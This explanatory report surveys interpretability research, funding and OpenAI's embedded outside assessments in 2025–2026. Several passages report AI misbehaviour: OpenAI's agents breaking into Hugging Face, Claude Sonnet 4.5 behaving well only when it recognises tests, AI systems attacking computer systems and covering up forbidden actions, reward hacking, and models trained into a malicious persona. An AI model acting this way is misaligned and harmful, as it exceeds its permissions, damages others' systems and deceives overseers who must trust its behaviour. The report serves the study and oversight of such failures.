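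The lab kept working on model internals, but with a different aim. Monitor's users have to interpret a list of neurons themselves. Predictive Concept Decoders, published in December 2025, trains one network to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. Both networks learn from whether the answers are right, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what a good feature looks like. In August 2026 Transluce extended a related method to models with a trillion parameters. In that method, a language model reads another model's activations and answers questions about them.

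One of the November 2025 reports, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also anticipated Cammarata's argument by eleven months. It found that researchers could use a fairly small set of ordinary neurons to trace how a model reaches an answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cited this work when he recommended Transluce to donors, and said it had made "fancy things like transcoders", which are close relatives of SAEs, unnecessary for this kind of tracing.

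### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Support for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside evaluators had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development.

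Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, listed in Transluce's *Governance*, in which more than 200 people called on all leading AI companies to embed evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors.

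Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The question is how well those tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

- The work lasts six weeks from early December 2026. The staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.
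- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

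Goodfire's task is closest to interpretability. Its researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals, monitor training runs and help with debugging. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also noted a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's approach to buy it. The work could be valuable to OpenAI, but a group that helps fix a training run is not well placed to judge that run for the public.

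The other two assessors look mainly for misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

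Critics thought this fell short of the access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought conversations with employees mattered because they reveal what outsiders have overlooked.

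OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups when nobody forced it to, but suspected a retreat because the announcement did not mention Altman's September pledge.

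The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than Slack. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce finds such a problem in an unreleased model, the board committee will learn of it but the public won't. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

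### Grant programmes

Transluce is unusual in having enough money to build its own tools. Many university groups and smaller non-profits rely on grants, and most of the large programmes fund AI safety as a whole, with interpretability as one eligible topic. Their headline figures are therefore higher than the amount interpretability received, and some are the amount on offer rather than the amount awarded.

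| Programme | Date | Amount | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | February 2025 | About $40 million | Offered | 21 areas of safety research |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science programme | February 2025 | $10 million | Awarded to 27 projects | Safety research in general |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million at launch | Offered; first awards in February 2026 | Alignment research |
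| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No budget | Recommended | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| US National Science Foundation grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric | 2024 | $9 million | Awarded | Interpretability |

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, expected to spend its $40 million over five months and was ready to spend more if it received enough good proposals. It accepted requests for anything from computing credits to the cost of starting a new organisation. Several of the 21 research areas were about interpretability, including finding better ways to represent features, using probes to monitor models, building benchmarks for interpretability methods and applying those methods to practical problems. Benchmarks and practical applications address the field's lack of an agreed measure of progress.

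Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Klemin, 2025). Its support for FAR.AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, shows why spending on interpretability is hard to isolate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made during 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. FAR.AI has published interpretability research, but the money also pays for robustness work, a governance team, fellowships and conferences.

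Some of this funding depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked Coefficient Giving's future grants to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Transluce may also be exposed because it relies on gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. A sharp fall in the companies' value could reduce donations to several safety groups at once, even if the need for their work stayed the same.

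Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave its 27 projects an average of about $370,000. These projects covered the science of AI safety broadly, but in 2026 the funder opened a separate call for interpretability research, seeking methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. Eric Schmidt also invested in Goodfire's Series B.

The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing from Amazon Web Services. It invited proposals for keeping advanced AI systems under human control from fields including interpretability, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million with new support from OpenAI and others, and the institute had awarded its first grants to about 60 projects. Only part of the fund counts as interpretability spending, because it covers many other subjects.

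In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made interpretability a federal research priority. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and resistance to attacks. The plan noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to trust in defence. However, it did not set aside any money for the programme.

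Before the plan, the National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a team led by Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric. This service runs large open-weight models on shared hardware and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. University groups can use it much as they could once use Ember.

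## Company budgets: the interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for interpretability out of their general research budgets, and none of them appears to publish the amount, whereas grant-makers usually announce what they give. The nearest public figure for Google DeepMind is its total spending in 2024, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing for its Gemini models. Staff numbers are a better guide to the investment, but they are also incomplete.

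### Did the teams grow in 2025?

Anthropic's team, which had 18 members in May 2024, has probably grown. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a hiring notice that was online in January 2026, called the team "fast-growing" and invited engineers and scientists to apply. But the notice gives no headcount, and companies tend to describe teams this way when recruiting.

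No comparable headcounts have been found for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists interpretability among the groups in OpenAI's Safety Systems division and among Google DeepMind's safety teams, but does not give their sizes. It puts safety staff of all kinds at under 5% of Anthropic's workforce and under 3% at each of the other two companies. All three published important interpretability research in 2025, but a team can publish more without hiring anyone. The claim that all three teams grew that year is plausible for Anthropic but unproven for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

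### Amodei's essay and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, the month Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies should spend more on this research. He wrote that developers cannot rule out deception by watching what a model does, since a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and other faults. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again. The second scan would be less reliable if the retraining had taught the model to evade it, which is also the main worry about Goodfire's intentional design.

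Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan arriving within 5 to 10 years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might come too late. Anthropic was therefore "doubling down". Its goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, much sooner than his own forecast of 2030 to 2035. He did not define "reliably" or "most", so people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the goal.

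He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability. He added that they had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic planned to use it to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending. He thought it was too early for governments to require scans, but wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing. He also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability to work.

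*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to the essay, disputes that this research offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author once believed that it did.

### Anthropic: from circuit tracing to safety checks

Much of Amodei's optimism came from circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. SAEs find features one at a time, whereas circuit tracing shows how features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation built from features, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is roughly

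f_s × w_st

where f_s is the strength of the first feature and w_st is the weight of the connection between them on that prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of the "Texas" feature.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The model therefore computes the intermediate step instead of recalling a memorised answer. When Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

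The researchers also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before it writes a line of verse. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same features, and larger models shared more features across languages.

These examples covered very little of the model. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei acknowledged that they had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

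The essay also describes an exercise closer to the MRI idea. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. But unlike a company checking a new model, these teams knew there was a fault to find.

Anthropic faced a real case later that year when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described that December. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness, and steered the model away from it.

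With the awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This was useful because the ordinary tests no longer measured what Anthropic wanted to know. But 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering removed only some of the awareness and may itself have caused some bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

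Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, together with new basic research on how models think and generalise.

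One reason was that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into these cases.

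Anthropic has not reached its 2027 goal. Lindsey says there is a growing need to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, and that the team must still improve and evaluate methods for monitoring activations. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, less than a month remained when he wrote. The team can now help explain particular failures, often after people have noticed them by other means, but it is far from having a scan that reliably finds most problems.

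### OpenAI: two studies and a search for outside help

OpenAI lost several safety leaders before 2025, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team and left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people and had worked on the GPT-4 sparse autoencoders. Leike now leads a safety team at Anthropic. In late 2025, Arb Research could not identify a named successor to Superalignment, although OpenAI still had an interpretability group.

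OpenAI's best-known interpretability result of 2025 was *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues. Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Wang's team reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad training data, then used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after training. Several features had become stronger, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in an affected model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

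This is one of the better arguments for SAEs, because the researchers did not know in advance that the model had, in effect, learned to play a bad character. But the repair was ordinary training, which did not depend on the SAE.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers tried to make language models easier to understand by training small ones with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that it did not need for simple programming tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse weights make a model of a given size less capable, and the researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leading models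 have many thousands of times more, so any benefit for them is uncertain and probably years away.

After the security breaches of summer 2026, OpenAI sought outside help. The Information reported its talks with Goodfire, and OpenAI also invited outside assessors to examine its models. Neither step shows whether its own interpretability team had grown, because a company might want to buy a specialist either to expand in the field or to make up for a team that is too small.

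### Google DeepMind tests its own main tool

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs, and in March 2025 it published a test of whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and compared the results with those of ordinary linear probes. They expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

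The researchers worked with Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight Google model, and read its activations at layer 20. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. To make the task harder, they hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

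They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

- The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.
- A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training examples.
- A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
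- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x′ instead of the original activations x, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost information about harmful intent that the probe needed, which helps explain the result. This may be because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or because it is, but the SAE failed to learn those concepts.

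The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the flaw by other means, given more time.

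That result covers only one task on one model, but other studies also cast doubt on the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many datasets and found no consistent advantage over simple alternatives. They could also find flaws in datasets without SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction, which had been the field's main measure of quality, is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

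Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. The researchers still thought SAEs were useful for exploring strange behaviour when nobody knows what to look for, as in OpenAI's persona study, and the company released the very large Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

### Pragmatic interpretability and the case for ambition

The disappointment with SAEs led to a broader change. In September 2025 Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability.

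Under this approach, a team picks a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then finds a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards the goal, such as suppressing test awareness in one of them. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complex ones only if those fail. The team's main example was the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which the direction that worked came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and SAEs did no better despite years of investment.

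Google DeepMind gave several reasons for doubting that full reverse engineering was within reach. SAE reconstructions have errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly work as agents over many steps, so explaining one predicted word explains very little of what they do. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without learning whether SAEs were useful.

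Supporters of ambitious research reply that this standard would have ruled out many great discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how a theory would change the world before they had it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with easier methods that ignore them. The projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, and these may not improve understanding.

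The second objection is more serious. Proxy tasks can mislead, and Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that passes its benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. But the team also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The argument from Newton and Darwin is weaker because it considers only the successes. Many scientists have followed their curiosity for decades without finding anything comparable. The team also sees a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years.

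Work on full reverse engineering has continued. Google DeepMind's team calls it one bet among several and does not want everyone to stop. Gao's sparse models and Cammarata's essay on neurons offer ways to pursue it without relying on SAEs. But since Anthropic changed its priorities in 2026, two of the three company teams have moved away from it as their main aim.

### How many people work on interpretability?

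Across the field, reverse engineering still had the most researchers in 2025. Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), a count in which two half-time researchers make one, for each line of research. The largest were:

| Line of research | Estimated FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| SAEs and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 |
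| Steering | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Data attribution (tracing behaviour to training examples) | 30–60 |

These ranges are best read as orders of magnitude. Adding them up would count some people several times, because a researcher can appear under more than one heading. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and said they were not specialists in most of the subjects. A reader also found invented paper titles in one entry outside interpretability, but the published version no longer contains those titles.

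A count by organisation gives a similar result. In September 2025, about 120 FTEs worked at organisations whose main safety topic was interpretability, including roughly 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. These numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The Anthropic figure seems to cover all its technical safety researchers, and 40 is probably too low for that group but may be too high for interpretability alone. The total excludes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety work spans several topics, and many university researchers. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than Wiblin's "hundreds", up from a handful five years earlier.

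The same data suggest that technical AI safety as a whole has grown by about 21% a year. But the calculation assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so the growth comes entirely from new organisations. It cannot show whether the teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind grew in 2025.
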